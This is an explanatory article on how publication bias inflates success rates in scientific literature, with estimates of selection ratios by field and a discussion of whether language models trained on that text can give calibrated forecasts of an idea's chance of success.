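# Can models trained on filtered text recover calibrated base rates of success?

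## What is a base rate of success, and how does filtering change it?

A base rate of success is the share of all attempts of a given kind that succeed, such as the share of drug candidates that reach the market or the share of new algorithms that beat the old ones. People need these rates to choose between ideas, and many now ask a large language model for them. A language model is a program that learns to predict text from a very large collection of it. The scientific part of that collection overrepresents successes, because researchers are more likely to write them up than failures and journals are more likely to publish them. A model trained on this literature may therefore overestimate a new idea's chance of success. There is still little direct evidence on whether current models do this, or whether statistical methods can correct the error.

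Suppose a liver researcher has a shortlist of existing drugs that might treat fibrosis, the scarring behind cirrhosis, and asks a model how likely each one is to work. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes such a shortlist. Gary Peltz of Stanford University picked two drugs from his own knowledge of the field, and Co-Scientist, an AI agent built on a language model, picked three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, while two of the agent's three blocked the scarring. The agent chose well, but that doesn't show it could reliably estimate each drug's chance of working, and Google DeepMind calls the calibration of confidence in open-ended scientific reasoning an unsolved problem.

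Requests of this sort are common. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 scientists on a ChatGPT plan for academics. Those who were developing a research question typically brought their own idea and asked the model to refine or evaluate it. The habit is probably rarer among scientists at large, since people who enrol in an AI plan are keener on AI than most. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed scientists who reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Overestimating every idea's chance of success by the same factor doesn't change how the ideas rank, but it makes the whole backlog look worth funding.

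Lee (2026), in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, argues that models inherit a picture of science in which most experiments succeed. Lee proposes a way to test this hypothesis on clinical trials but reports no results.

### Attempts and the record

An attempt is one try at an idea, whether or not anyone wrote it up. The fibrosis shortlist contains five attempts, one per drug. The base rate, written π, is the share of attempts that succeed under a stated definition of success. If success means less scarring in the cell test, two of the five attempts succeeded, so π for the shortlist was 40%. Five attempts are far too few to estimate π for fibrosis drugs in general. A complete record lists every attempt, whatever its result.

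Training text is an incomplete record of results. The filter is everything that makes some results more likely than others to enter that text. For example, a researcher drops a dull result, a referee rejects one, or a web crawler collects press releases and misses dissertations. Google DeepMind had more reason to report its fibrosis results than it would have had if all five drugs had failed.

The selection ratio, ρ, measures the strength of the filter. It is the probability that a success enters the record divided by the probability that a failure does. If every success gets in and one failure in ten does, ρ is 10. The positive share is the fraction of recorded results that are successes, which is the figure a reader would get by counting papers.

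### The odds formula

The filter's effect is easiest to follow in odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A 20% chance of success gives odds of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, or one to four.

Let there be N attempts, and let a success enter the record with probability a and a failure with probability b, so that ρ = a/b. The record then holds about N × π × a successes and N × (1 − π) × b failures. Dividing the first number by the second removes N and leaves

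odds in the record = π/(1 − π) × a/b = true odds × ρ.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 attempts succeed, and all 200 successes are published but only 80 of the 800 failures are. The positive share of the published record is then 200/280, or 71%, although the true success rate is 20%. The formula gives the same answer. The true odds of success are 0.25, and successes are 10 times as likely to be published as failures, so the odds in the published record are 2.5, which is a probability of 2.5/3.5, or 71%.

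For a given base rate, the share of successes in the record depends only on the ratio of a to b. If journals had printed half of the successes and 5% of the failures, the record would have shrunk to 100 successes and 40 failures, but the share of successes would have been the same. The size of a literature therefore doesn't show how strongly filtering has favoured successes. When one filter follows another, their ratios multiply. If publication favours successes tenfold, and the later selection of training text favours published successes twofold over published failures, the model's text has a ρ of 20.

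The same selection ratio does very different damage at different base rates, as these positive shares show:

| True base rate | ρ = 2 | ρ = 10 | ρ = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 34% | 61% |
| 20% | 33% | 71% | 88% |
| 50% | 67% | 91% | 97% |

When ρ is 10, filtering makes a field's success rate look about seven times as high as it is if one idea in twenty works, but less than twice as high if half of them work. In log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds), the filter adds the same amount at every base rate, ln ρ, which is about 2.3 when ρ is 10. In the example, it moves the log-odds from −1.39 to 0.92.

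Anyone who knows ρ can run the calculation backwards. With s for the positive share,

π = s / (s + ρ(1 − s)).

Putting 71% and 10 into the formula gives 20%. Counting gives the same result. Each published failure represents ten that occurred, so the 80 published failures represent 800 actual failures, and 200 successes in 1,000 attempts is 20%.

### What counts as a success

How likely something is to work depends on what counts as working. Most statistical research on filtering defines success as a statistically significant result. A p-value is the probability, if there is no effect, of getting data at least as far from "no effect" as the observed data. By convention, a result is significant when p is below 0.05. A z-value is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, which is the typical size of its sampling error. A z-value above 1.96 or below -1.96 corresponds to p below 0.05.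 Statistical power is the probability that a study will produce a significant result when an effect of a given size exists. If a study's z-value would average 2 over many repetitions, its power is only about 50%, because nearly half of the repetitions would fall short of 1.96.

Power is not a base rate, because some of the effects researchers test for do not exist. In *Beyond Publication-Bias Detection*, Schimmack (2026) distinguishes power from the expected discovery rate, which is the average chance of a significant result across a whole set of studies, including studies of effects that don't exist. When success means a significant result, the expected discovery rate is the base rate, π.

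The base rate of true effects can differ from the base rate of significant results, as the same 1,000 attempts can show. Suppose 300 of them test a real effect with 55% power and 700 test an effect that does not exist. The real effects yield 165 significant results, and the other 700 attempts yield 35 by chance at the 5% threshold. The base rate of significance is therefore 20%, while the base rate of true effects is 30%. If all 200 significant results are published, as before, along with a tenth of the rest, real effects make up 64% of the published record. An attempt at a real effect is then about four times as likely to be published as an attempt at a nonexistent one. The selection ratio is therefore about 4 when success means a true effect, compared with 10 when it means significance, so using the significance ratio to adjust a forecast about true effects would overcorrect it.

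Successful replication, in which a second team repeats a study and finds the effect again, is a stricter standard than significance, but the success rate depends on how replication is judged. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports attempts to repeat 274 positive claims from 164 papers, with samples large enough to give a median power of 99.6% to detect the original effect. The replicators found a significant result in the original pattern for 151 claims, or 55.1%. Thirteen ways of judging a replication gave success rates from 28.6% to 74.8%, a wider spread than the one between disciplines, which ran from 42.5% to 63.1%. Because the denominator includes only published positive claims, we can't infer from these rates how often ideas in those fields work.

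In machine learning, success usually means beating a baseline, an existing method used for comparison. Lee cites a review by McGreivy and Hakim of 82 articles that used machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow. Of these, 93% claimed to outperform standard numerical methods, but 79% of those claims relied on weak baselines. That leaves about one article in five that claimed to beat a fair baseline. The odds formula can't correct for this, because it restores missing failures, and a win over a weak baseline may be a failure recorded as a success.

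Drug approval is a useful measure of success because a regulator decides it. More than 90% of candidates that enter clinical trials are never approved, according to a 2022 review cited by Lee, so the base rate is below 10%. This rate depends as much on what counts as an attempt as on what counts as a success. A candidate has to pass several trials, and if it had an even chance in each of three, it would have a one in eight chance of passing them all. A model can therefore give 50% for "the trial succeeds" and 12% for "the drug succeeds" without contradicting itself.

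### Calibration, discrimination and scores

Forecasts can have poor calibration or poor discrimination, and the two problems are largely independent. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so that 30% of the ideas given a 30% chance work. Discrimination is the ability to give successes higher probabilities than failures, whatever the average level. A forecaster who gives each of the 1,000 attempts a 20% chance is perfectly calibrated but doesn't discriminate at all. If the forecaster instead gives every eventual success 90% and every eventual failure 60%, discrimination is perfect, but the average forecast is 66% when only 20% of attempts succeed. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) treats the two as separate domains and notes that researchers report discrimination more often, even though poor calibration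 leads doctors to treat too many patients or too few.

The Brier score is the usual way to grade both at once. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, coded 1 for success and 0 for failure, so lower scores are better. A 30% forecast for an idea that fails scores 0.3², or 0.09. On the 1,000 attempts, the forecaster who says 20% every time scores 0.16, which is better than the 0.29 scored by the forecaster who ranks them perfectly.

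Hebling Vieira (2026), in *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition*, gives a formula that locates the loss. With F for the forecasts, Y for the outcomes, μ for a mean, σ for a standard deviation and r for the correlation between forecasts and outcomes, the Brier score equals

(σ_F − σ_Y)² + 2σ_Fσ_Y(1 − r) + (μ_F − μ_Y)².

None of the terms can be negative. The first penalises forecasts that vary too much or too little, the second penalises imperfect correlation with the outcomes, and the third, "calibration in the large", penalises a wrong average. For the perfect ranker they are 0.08, 0 and 0.21. Nearly three quarters of its loss therefore comes from getting the average wrong, which is probably the main harm a filtered literature does.

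The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) defines this as a penalty that a forecaster minimises, on average, by stating the probability it believes (for a strictly proper rule, only by doing so). If an idea has a 20% chance of success, the average penalty is 0.16 for a forecast of 20% and 0.17 for a forecast of 10% or 30%. The absolute difference between forecast and outcome is not a proper scoring rule, because a forecaster who believes the chance is 20% would minimise its average penalty by saying 0%.

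Brier scores from different sets of attempts are hard to compare because they depend partly on the base rate of success. As *PredictaBoard* (2025) points out, always forecasting the base rate q gives a score of q(1 − q), which is 0.16 when the base rate is 20% and 0.25 when it is 50%.

A proper score gives the best average result to forecasts that match the success rate among the outcomes scored, even when those outcomes have been filtered. On all 1,000 attempts, a constant forecast of 20% scores 0.16 and a constant forecast of 71% scores 0.42, where lower is better. On the 280 published results, the 20% forecast scores 0.47 and the 71% forecast scores 0.20. Someone who grades forecasts against the published record will therefore prefer the distorted 71% forecast, and can't detect the distortion from the score alone.

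### When the selection ratio is unknown

The example gave ρ, so it was easy to calculate the 20% base rate from the 71% of published results that were successes. In a real literature, readers see only the published share, which isn't enough to determine both the base rate and ρ. If 71% of published results are successes, it could be that 71% of attempts succeed and there is no filter, or that 20% succeed and ρ is 10.

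Meta-analysis is the statistical practice of pooling the results of many studies to answer one question. Meta-analysts have long had to work from filtered records. Their selection models use the pattern of published results, not just the number of successes, to jointly estimate the filter and the true distribution of results. This makes the models natural candidates for use on training text.

The quantities already match. Mathur and VanderWeele (2020), in *Sensitivity analysis for publication bias in meta-analyses*, use a ratio η, the number of times likelier a significant positive result is to be published than any other. That is ρ with one particular definition of success. Their attempts are all the hypothesis tests that anyone conducted and that would have belonged in the meta-analysis if published, so ten papers with two experiments behind each make twenty attempts, even if some papers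 mention only one. They leave open whether authors, referees or editors do the filtering. Schimmack works with the inverse, a weight w = 1/ρ, and calculates it from the expected discovery rate (EDR) and the observed discovery rate (ODR), the share of reported results that are significant:

w = EDR(1 − ODR) / (ODR(1 − EDR)).

This is the odds formula solved for the filter. In Schimmack's example, 100 studies have an average power of 50%, and half of the nonsignificant results are missing. That leaves 50 significant results and 25 nonsignificant ones, so the observed success rate is 67% when the true rate is 50%.

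A ρ of 10 is within the range of published estimates. For one meta-analysis, on C-reactive protein (a marker of inflammation in the blood) and heart disease, *Publication Bias in Recent Meta-Analyses* put the ratio for significant positive results between 6.97 and 30.7. With a positive share of 71%, a ratio of 6.97 implies a base rate of 26%, and a ratio of 30.7 implies a base rate of 7.5%.

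## How strongly is the published record filtered?

The most direct way to measure a selection ratio is to take a list of attempts made before the results were known and check which were published. Few fields keep such lists. Where they exist, the ratios are mostly below 10. Estimates of 20 or more come from fields without a complete record and depend on assumptions about what is missing.

### Survey experiments

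Time-sharing Experiments for the Social Sciences (TESS) is an American programme that runs survey experiments on nationally representative samples. Researchers submit proposals, referees review them, and TESS runs the best ones. Its archive lists every study it has run, whether or not a paper followed. Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014), in *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences*, traced the studies that TESS ran between 2002 and 2012. They searched for papers and asked the researchers by email about more than 100 studies for which they had found none. They sorted 221 studies by how the researchers described their own results: strong if the tests supported all or most of the hypotheses, null if all or most were unsupported, and mixed otherwise.

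| Result | Studies | Never written up | Written, not published | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 91 | 4 | 31 | 56 (62%) |
| Mixed | 82 | 10 | 32 | 40 (49%) |
| Null | 48 | 31 | 7 | 10 (21%) |

Strong results were three times as likely to be published as null results, so ρ is about 3 if we exclude studies with mixed results. Nearly all of the filtering happened before submission. Researchers never wrote up 65% of the null results, compared with 4% of the strong ones. Of the studies they wrote up, 59% of those with null results and 64% of those with strong results were published, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

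Franco and colleagues also received 26 detailed emails from researchers who had got null results and not written them up. Fifteen had given up because they thought a null result had no chance of publication. Two later published papers supporting their original hypothesis with data from smaller convenience samples, so the literature includes their positive results but not the earlier null ones.

The ratio is probably higher than 3 for social science as a whole. TESS requires samples large enough to detect an effect, and getting a study accepted takes months of work, so researchers who use it have more reason than most to publish whatever they find.

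The filter may have weakened since. Moniz, Druckman and Freese surveyed people who had applied to TESS between late 2012 and early 2018, and reported the results in a 2023 draft, *Knowledge Production Processes*. Their sample included 107 funded studies. Of the 61 with a significant main result, 75% were published, compared with 46% of the other 46, a ratio of about 1.7. The ratio was 1.6 for 268 projects that TESS had turned down but the researchers had carried out anyway. Journals accepted funded studies at almost the same rate whatever the result (82% and 81% of submissions). The published version of the draft, *The file drawer problem in social science survey experiments* (2025), concludes that researchers still fail to write up insignificant results, but much less often than in the previous decade.

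Some of that improvement may come from the change in categories. Moniz and colleagues asked only whether the main hypothesis was significant, with no "mixed" option. If we count the mixed studies in the earlier data as null, 38% of the combined group was published, and the earlier ratio falls to 1.6, no higher than the later one. If we count them as strong, the earlier ratio is 2.7. The size of the decline therefore depends on how the later respondents classified mixed results, which nobody recorded.

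### Drug trials and economics trials

For antidepressants, published studies can be compared with the records of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* (Nissen, Magidson and colleagues, 2016) reports figures from a 2008 analysis by Turner and colleagues, which covered 74 registered studies. Journals published 37 of the 38 positive studies as positive. They published three of the 24 negative studies as negative and another five as positive, because the researchers had reframed the results.

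A positive study was about three times as likely as a negative one to appear at all, but eight times as likely to appear under its true result. *Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research* cites a later analysis by De Vries and colleagues, in which 98% of positive antidepressant trials and 48% of negative ones were published. That gives a selection ratio of about 2, presumably for appearing at all. The ratio for appearing under the true result matters more to anyone learning success rates from the text. The journals contained 42 apparent successes and three failures, a positive share of 93%, compared with 61% in the FDA's list. Suppression and reframing together multiplied the apparent odds of success by almost 9.

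The approval rate for drug candidates, which is below 10%, isn't directly comparable with the 93% of published antidepressant trials that look positive, because a candidate usually goes through several trials. Comparing the two gives a selection ratio above 100, but most of that comes from the mismatch in units. To calculate a ratio for candidates, we would need to know what share of all the candidates discussed in the literature were approved, and the trial counts don't include that.

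In economics, many results go unreported, but null results do not seem to go unreported more often than significant ones. In *Beyond Publication Bias*, Hoces de la Guardia, Miguel and colleagues (2026) listed the hypotheses that economists had registered for randomised trials and looked for results eight or nine years later. They found none for 58% of the hypotheses, but 64% of the results they did find were null, so the public record contained many failures. In a follow-up experiment, sending the economists a partly filled-in report of results, with or without an offer of research assistance, raised the share of hypotheses with a result by about six percentage points. The recovered results had the same mix of null and significant findings as the earlier ones.

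If the other missing results resemble the recovered ones, ρ is close to 1. That is a big assumption, because the researchers recovered only about a ninth of the missing results, and those came from authors willing to answer. Many of the missing hypotheses also never had a result to report. Authors explained why 653 were missing, and about half of those had no data or belonged to a trial that failed or never took place.

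### Registered Reports

Psychology has no equivalent list of attempts, but it has a publishing format that should remove most of the filter. For a Registered Report, referees review a study's plan and the journal decides whether to publish before the results exist. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 Registered Reports with 152 randomly chosen standard papers, taking the first hypothesis tested in each. The data supported 96% of the hypotheses in the standard papers and 44% of those in the Registered Reports. If 44% is the base rate for both groups, the odds of success rise from about 0.8 to 24 in the standard papers, so ρ is about 30.

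The two groups probably don't test comparable hypotheses. Researchers may prefer the format for claims they distrust, such as contested findings they want to replicate, which would make 44% too low a base rate for ordinary psychology. If the true rate for the hypotheses behind standard papers were 60%, ρ would be 16, and if it were 80%, ρ would be 6.

According to *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability*, 353 researchers reviewed pairs of papers on similar topics, one a Registered Report and one not. They rated the two kinds equally novel and creative, and the Registered Reports more rigorous. So authors don't seem to be using Registered Reports for their less original ideas. But the ratings don't show whether the two kinds of paper tested hypotheses that were equally likely to be true, because a novel idea can be either likely or unlikely.

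Registered Reports are also more rigorous because they restrict a researcher's freedom over the analysis. A researcher with that freedom can try several versions until one is significant, which turns a failure into a recorded success without hiding any study. Scheel and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap, less publication bias and fewer false positives in Registered Reports, and the figure of 30 includes both.

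Other comparisons in psychology find much smaller differences. *Preregistration in practice* lists two that group Registered Reports with ordinary preregistered studies, whose authors file a plan in advance but can still choose not to publish the results. Schäfer and Schwarz found 64% positive results in preregistered work and 79% elsewhere, and Toth and colleagues found 48% and 66%. Both pairs imply an odds ratio of about 2, which is probably too low because the preregistered studies were also filtered.

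Parapsychology offers an unusual check because its base rate may be known from theory. *Study preregistration* reports that 16% of the hypotheses in preregistered parapsychological work had significant results, compared with 47% in the rest. If the effects don't exist, which the paper allows is possible, about 5% of honest tests should reach significance. A positive share of 47% then implies a selection ratio of about 17, which again includes the effect of flexible analysis.

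### Political science

In *It must be very hard to publish null results*, Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock (2026) used a language model to code 101,475 articles from 156 political science journals published between 2010 and 2024. The coding covers the findings that authors chose to put in their abstracts. Of the 39,820 articles that used statistical inference, 94% had at least one significant finding in the abstract, 18% had at least one null finding, and 1.7% had only null findings.

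The share of null-only abstracts hardly changed between 2010–2014 (1.8%) and 2020–2024 (1.7%), although preregistration and data sharing spread quickly in between. The share was 3.1% for experiments and 6.3% for preregistered articles. The *Journal of Experimental Political Science* had the highest share of any journal, at 13%, while eleven journals each had no more than one null-only abstract among at least 100 statistical articles.

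To turn a positive share into a selection ratio, Briggs and colleagues need a base rate, and they build one from assumptions. They start with average statistical power of 25%, an estimate for the discipline by Arel-Bundock and colleagues. They then suppose that three quarters of the hypotheses political scientists test are true, which they call generous. With the usual 5% threshold, the chance that a test comes out significant is

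0.75 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.20,

so four tests in five should be null.

An article usually contains several tests, and its abstract can focus on a single significant result. Briggs and colleagues take five independent tests per study as their main case. If each test has a 20% chance of being significant, the chance that all five are null is 0.8⁵, or 33%, so about 672 of 1,000 studies would have a significant result to report.

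The last step is to fit these numbers to the published abstracts. If all 672 studies with a significant result were published, then only about 12 of the other 328 (3.8%) could have been, given how rare null-only abstracts are. A study with at least one significant result is therefore about 26 times as likely to be published as a study with none.

Briggs and colleagues' range of one to two orders of magnitude applies to individual tests. They calculate that a null result has a 0.8% chance of reaching a published abstract if every test in the study is null, compared with 100% for a significant result, a ratio of 125. If the study also has a significant result, they estimate the null result's chance at about 5%, a ratio of 20, by fitting it to the 16% of abstracts that report both null and significant findings.

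The ratio for whole studies depends heavily on how many tests each study contains. With the other assumptions unchanged, it is about 220 for one test per study and about 7 for ten, because with ten tests almost every study would find something to report. Keeping five tests but doubling the power to 50% lowers it to about 5. The ratio for individual tests stays above 10 in all these cases, so Briggs and colleagues have good reason to call the selection strong. But for estimating how often a whole study succeeds, almost any ratio between 5 and 200 is defensible.

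Two features of the data push the estimate up. Null results that appear in a table but not in the abstract count as missing. And a search through alternative analyses for a significant result looks the same in these data as a suppressed study, as Briggs and colleagues acknowledge. Still, the filter across political science is probably stronger than the TESS ratio of 3. About 9% of the published TESS studies were null, three times the share of null-only abstracts among political science experiments, so TESS researchers seem to publish null results more readily than their colleagues do.

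### Machine learning

The best figures for machine learning come from McGreivy and Hakim and cover its use on the equations of fluid flow. According to Lee, they attribute the shortage of negative results to researchers almost never publishing when machine learning fails to win. Since 93% of the articles claim that machine learning beat the standard method, the odds of success in the literature are about 13 to 1. If half of all attempts really beat the standard method, ρ would be 13, and if a fifth did, it would be 53.

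Nobody has a list of the attempts, though, and the weak baselines could also explain the high share of positive results. Researchers who can choose a weak baseline will usually beat it, so they will have few failures to suppress. In the extreme case, the positive share could reach 93% with a selection ratio of 1.

### Replication rates and the "null result gap"

Large replication projects are often cited as evidence of how much the literature exaggerates. The biggest is SCORE, funded by the US defence research agency DARPA. According to the New York Times (2026), it involved 865 researchers and 3,900 social science papers. SCORE's replication study, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, reports a success rate of 55% for individual claims and 49% when each paper counts once.

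We can't infer much about the missing failures from either rate. In the earlier example of 1,000 attempts, 200 results were significant and 165 of those reflected real effects. If other teams repeated all 200 with very large samples, about 83% would replicate. That figure would be the same however many of the 800 failures journals had published, because the teams would repeat only the successes.

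In *Dead Science Walking*, Chauhan (2026) measures filtering by the "null result gap", which is the share of published hypotheses that the literature presents as successful minus the share that are true or replicate. For psychology, Chauhan uses 92% and 36%, which gives a gap of 0.56. The 36% is the replication rate that the Open Science Collaboration reported for 100 studies in 2015. The estimated gaps for drug discovery and cancer biology are 0.60 and 0.35. Chauhan describes all three gaps as order-of-magnitude figures.

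The gap and a selection ratio measure different things, because both terms of the gap describe published work. The 36% is not the share of psychologists' ideas that succeed, and treating it as a base rate would give an unjustified ρ of about 20. In the example, where journals suppress failures tenfold, the positive share is 71% and the replication rate is 83%, so the same subtraction gives minus 12 points. A large gap is a reason to distrust published successes, but a forecaster can't use it to work out how many failed attempts went unpublished.

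Chauhan argues that automated research systems amplify the gap by a factor of 1.4 when they retrieve papers, 1.3 when they write and 1.2 when they evaluate, for a total of 2.18. These multipliers are assumptions, which Chauhan motivates with findings about other things, such as how often language models overgeneralise when they summarise a paper or prefer whichever answer comes first. The definition also requires every multiplier to be at least 1, so the product can't show a system correcting the bias. Successive selection ratios can be multiplied together, but the gap is a difference between two percentages, and multiplying it can give impossible values. For psychology, the result is 1.22, when the largest possible gap is 1. Chauhan says that the index isn't a probability and that nobody has yet calibrated it on a working system.

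### Estimates by field

Only the two TESS rows and the antidepressant row in the table compare published results with a list of attempts under a matching definition of success. The first TESS row leaves out mixed results, and the antidepressant row counts reframed trials as they appeared in print.

| Field and unit | Positive share | Best estimate of the base rate | Implied ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| TESS studies, 2002–2012 | 85% | 65%, complete record | 3 |
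| TESS studies, 2012–2018 | 69% | 57%, survey of applicants | 1.7 |
| Antidepressant trials | 93% | 61%, FDA record | 9 |
| Registered economics hypotheses | 36% | Similar, from recovered results | About 1, if the rest are alike |
| Psychology, first hypothesis | 96% | 44%, Registered Reports | 30, if comparable |
| Political science studies | 98% of abstracts with a finding | 67%, assumed power and prevalence | 26, with five tests per study |
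| Machine learning for fluid equations | 93% | None | Unknown |
| Drug candidates, to approval | No matching figure | Under 10% | Unknown |

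## What can a language model learn about success rates from filtered text?

If a model only repeated the success rates in its training text, its forecasts would reproduce the filter's full bias. In the example of 1,000 attempts, it would forecast 71% when the true rate is 20%. Training pushes a model towards the frequencies in its text, but the text also includes discussions of failure and explanations of why things work, which the model can also use in its forecasts.

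### Why training favours the published rate

Training begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. Researchers call a model that has had only this training a base model. After each prediction, the training program calculates a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and adjusts the model to reduce it. Suppose a fraction s of the abstracts that begin in a certain way go on to report a success, and the rest report a failure. If the model gives success a probability p, its average loss is

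−s ln p − (1 − s) ln(1 − p),

which is lowest when p = s. For the 280 published results in the example, s is 71%. A model that gives 71% has an average loss of 0.60, and one that gives the true rate of 20% has a loss of 1.21. Like the Brier score, this loss is a proper scoring rule, so on a filtered record it rewards the filtered rate.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) argue in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that the same pressure applies to the meaning of an answer as well as to single tokens. If a model puts 70% on its preferred answer to some class of questions but is right only 60% of the time, lowering that probability across the class would reduce the loss, and training should find an improvement that simple. They sampled many answers to each question from models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Base models that answered in a word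 or a sentence were well calibrated. But calibration always refers to a particular set of cases, so a model can be perfectly calibrated on published results and still overestimate the success rate among attempts by 51 percentage points.

Training also gives more weight to attempts that the text mentions more often. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) shows that if 20% of the birthdays in a training text appear only once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The result applies to arbitrary facts, which a model can't work out from a pattern. A failure that one paper reports and nobody cites is probably almost as hard to learn, while later papers and press coverage repeat a famous success many times. The effective selection ratio in a training corpus may therefore be higher than the ratio among papers.

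The success rates a model learns depend on context. In psychology, Registered Reports find support for far fewer of their hypotheses than standard papers do, so a good base model should report positive results less often when it continues a Registered Report's abstract than when it continues a standard one. If a prompt presents an idea in the style of a standard abstract's opening, the model's continuations should report success at the higher rate.

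### Continuing an abstract and answering a question

A researcher who asks a model "how likely is this to work?" wants a probability, not a continuation of an abstract. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) uses a biased coin to show that the right answer depends on the task. A model that continues the sentence "the coin landed on" should say "heads" as often as people write it, which may be more often than the coin lands that way. A model scored on how accurately it predicts the next toss should always say heads, even if the chance of heads is only 60%. It should answer 60% only when asked for the probability of heads.

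Wagner and Abend argue that the frequencies in a text match the frequencies of events only if the text reports events completely and faithfully. Published text does not meet that condition. Asking a yes-or-no question adds another distortion. If an idea has a 20% chance of success, the most accurate answer to "will it work?" is always no, but a model that had learned the published success rate of 71% should always answer yes. So the probability a model gives to the word "yes" can be far from its best estimate of the idea's chances, in either direction. Wagner and Abend recommend asking the model directly for a probability, though they concede that the probabilities models state are often poorly calibrated.

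Asking models to state a probability did work better in a test on population statistics. In *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025) asked models about facts such as the share of American 16-year-olds who have ever used marijuana. Their scale runs from 0, for an answer no better than a crude guess, to 100, for one that matches the survey data as closely as sampling error allows. The best average scores were 22 on simple questions and 17 on questions with several conditions when they used the probabilities that models gave to each answer option. The best averages were 41 and 33 when they asked for the probability itself.

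Those scores are still poor. On a subset of the harder questions, a model that gave the national average for every subgroup would have scored 46, so the models got almost no credit for knowing how subgroups differ. The models date from 2025 or earlier, but the questions were easier in one respect than questions about research, because official survey results are published whatever they show.

### Three sources for a forecast

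A language model can base its forecast for a new idea on the frequency of reported successes, explicit statements about failure, or knowledge of the mechanisms involved.

Lee worries about forecasts that come from copied frequencies. *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (2026) makes the same argument about companies, that if most text about firms concerns survivors, a model learns what the world looks like given survival. Forecasts from this source should be most inflated where the filter is strongest. They should be much too high for psychology and, if the missing results resemble the recovered ones, about right for registered economics trials. They should also differ little between ideas whose abstracts would look alike.

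A forecast needn't contain the whole distortion. The pass-through, λ, is the fraction of the filter's effect on the log-odds that appears in a model's forecasts:

forecast log-odds = true log-odds + λ ln ρ.

With a base rate of 20% and ρ = 10, the forecast is 20% when λ = 0, 44% when λ = 0.5, and 71% when λ = 1.

Explicit statements about failure could bring λ down even if the model never sees the missing results. Medical papers state that more than 90% of drug candidates fail, and psychologists have argued about failed replications for more than a decade. A model can learn those statements as it learns any other fact. If models learn about failure rates mainly this way, their forecasts should be best in fields whose failures are much discussed. Forecasts might then be better for a heavily filtered field where researchers often discuss failures than for a lightly filtered field where they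 rarely do.

But most of these statements are not about the success rate of new ideas. Approval rates cover whole drug candidates, not single trials, and replication rates cover only published successes. The model also has to find the relevant figure and apply it. When Plečko and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 web access for 11 tasks on which it had scored zero, it scored zero on all of them again.

A model can use knowledge of mechanisms to judge a particular idea without knowing any success rate. For example, a model that has learned how scar tissue forms in the liver can favour a drug that interrupts the process. Such knowledge should help a model tell better ideas from worse ones within a field, which would fit Co-Scientist's choice of fibrosis drugs, but the model's estimates of success could still be too high or too low on average. Filtering also affects this knowledge, because much of the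 evidence about mechanisms comes from published successes. If five laboratories try to block a pathway and only the one that succeeds reports it, the pathway will look like a better target than it is.

### Yellow bananas

Reporting bias, people's tendency not to write down what everyone knows, is a simpler filter that researchers have studied for longer. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) note in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* that "people murder" is more likely to appear in text than "people breathe". According to Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Shwartz and Choi (2020) found that early language models overestimated rare events and actions. Shwartz and Choi also examined colours, but they used word pairs from Wikipedia as the reference for true colours, and Wikipedia also has a reporting bias. Checking a model's estimates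 of success rates against published results would repeat that mistake.

In *The World of an Octopus* (2021), Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues asked crowdworkers to rate how often each of 521 common objects has each of 11 colours. In Google Books, "green banana" is more than four times as common as "yellow banana", because writers mention the colour mainly when it is unusual. The colours produced by the language models GPT-2, RoBERTa and ALBERT were closer to the text than to human judgement. Text was a particularly poor guide for objects with one typical colour. Writers gave a colour in about 6% of mentions of such objects, compared with 20% for objects that come in any colour.

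Larger models did much better. For objects with one typical colour, picking the most common colour in Google Books gives the right answer 44% of the time. Liu and colleagues found that the largest versions of GPT-3 and PaLM, with 175 and 540 billion parameters, were right 82% and 81% of the time when the prompt included five worked examples. Without the examples, they were right 71% and 53% of the time.

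The examples also brought the models' answers closer to human judgement than to the text counts. Across all the objects, the two models' colour rankings without examples had correlations of about 0.65 with the text counts and 0.45 with human judgement. With five examples, the correlations were 0.62 and 0.66 with human judgement, and 0.56 and 0.60 with the text counts. The models and their training text hadn't changed, so the models must have learned both how people write about objects and what the objects look like, and the prompt affected which of these their answers reflected. Many writers mention green bananas, but few write that most bananas are green, and Liu and colleagues suggest that large models may have learned how the word "most" works.

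"Most new drugs fail" could help a forecaster in the same way. But unlike the colour of a banana, which everyone knows and some people write down, the share of political scientists' hypotheses that succeed is unknown, so there may be no correct sentence about it for a model to learn. Success is also subtler than colour, because success and failure are usually both possible. Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022), in *Event knowledge in large language models*, found that five models almost always gave a higher probability to a teacher buying a laptop than to a laptop buying a teacher. The models less consistently gave a higher probability to a nanny tutoring a boy than to a boy tutoring a nanny, which is unlikely but possible.

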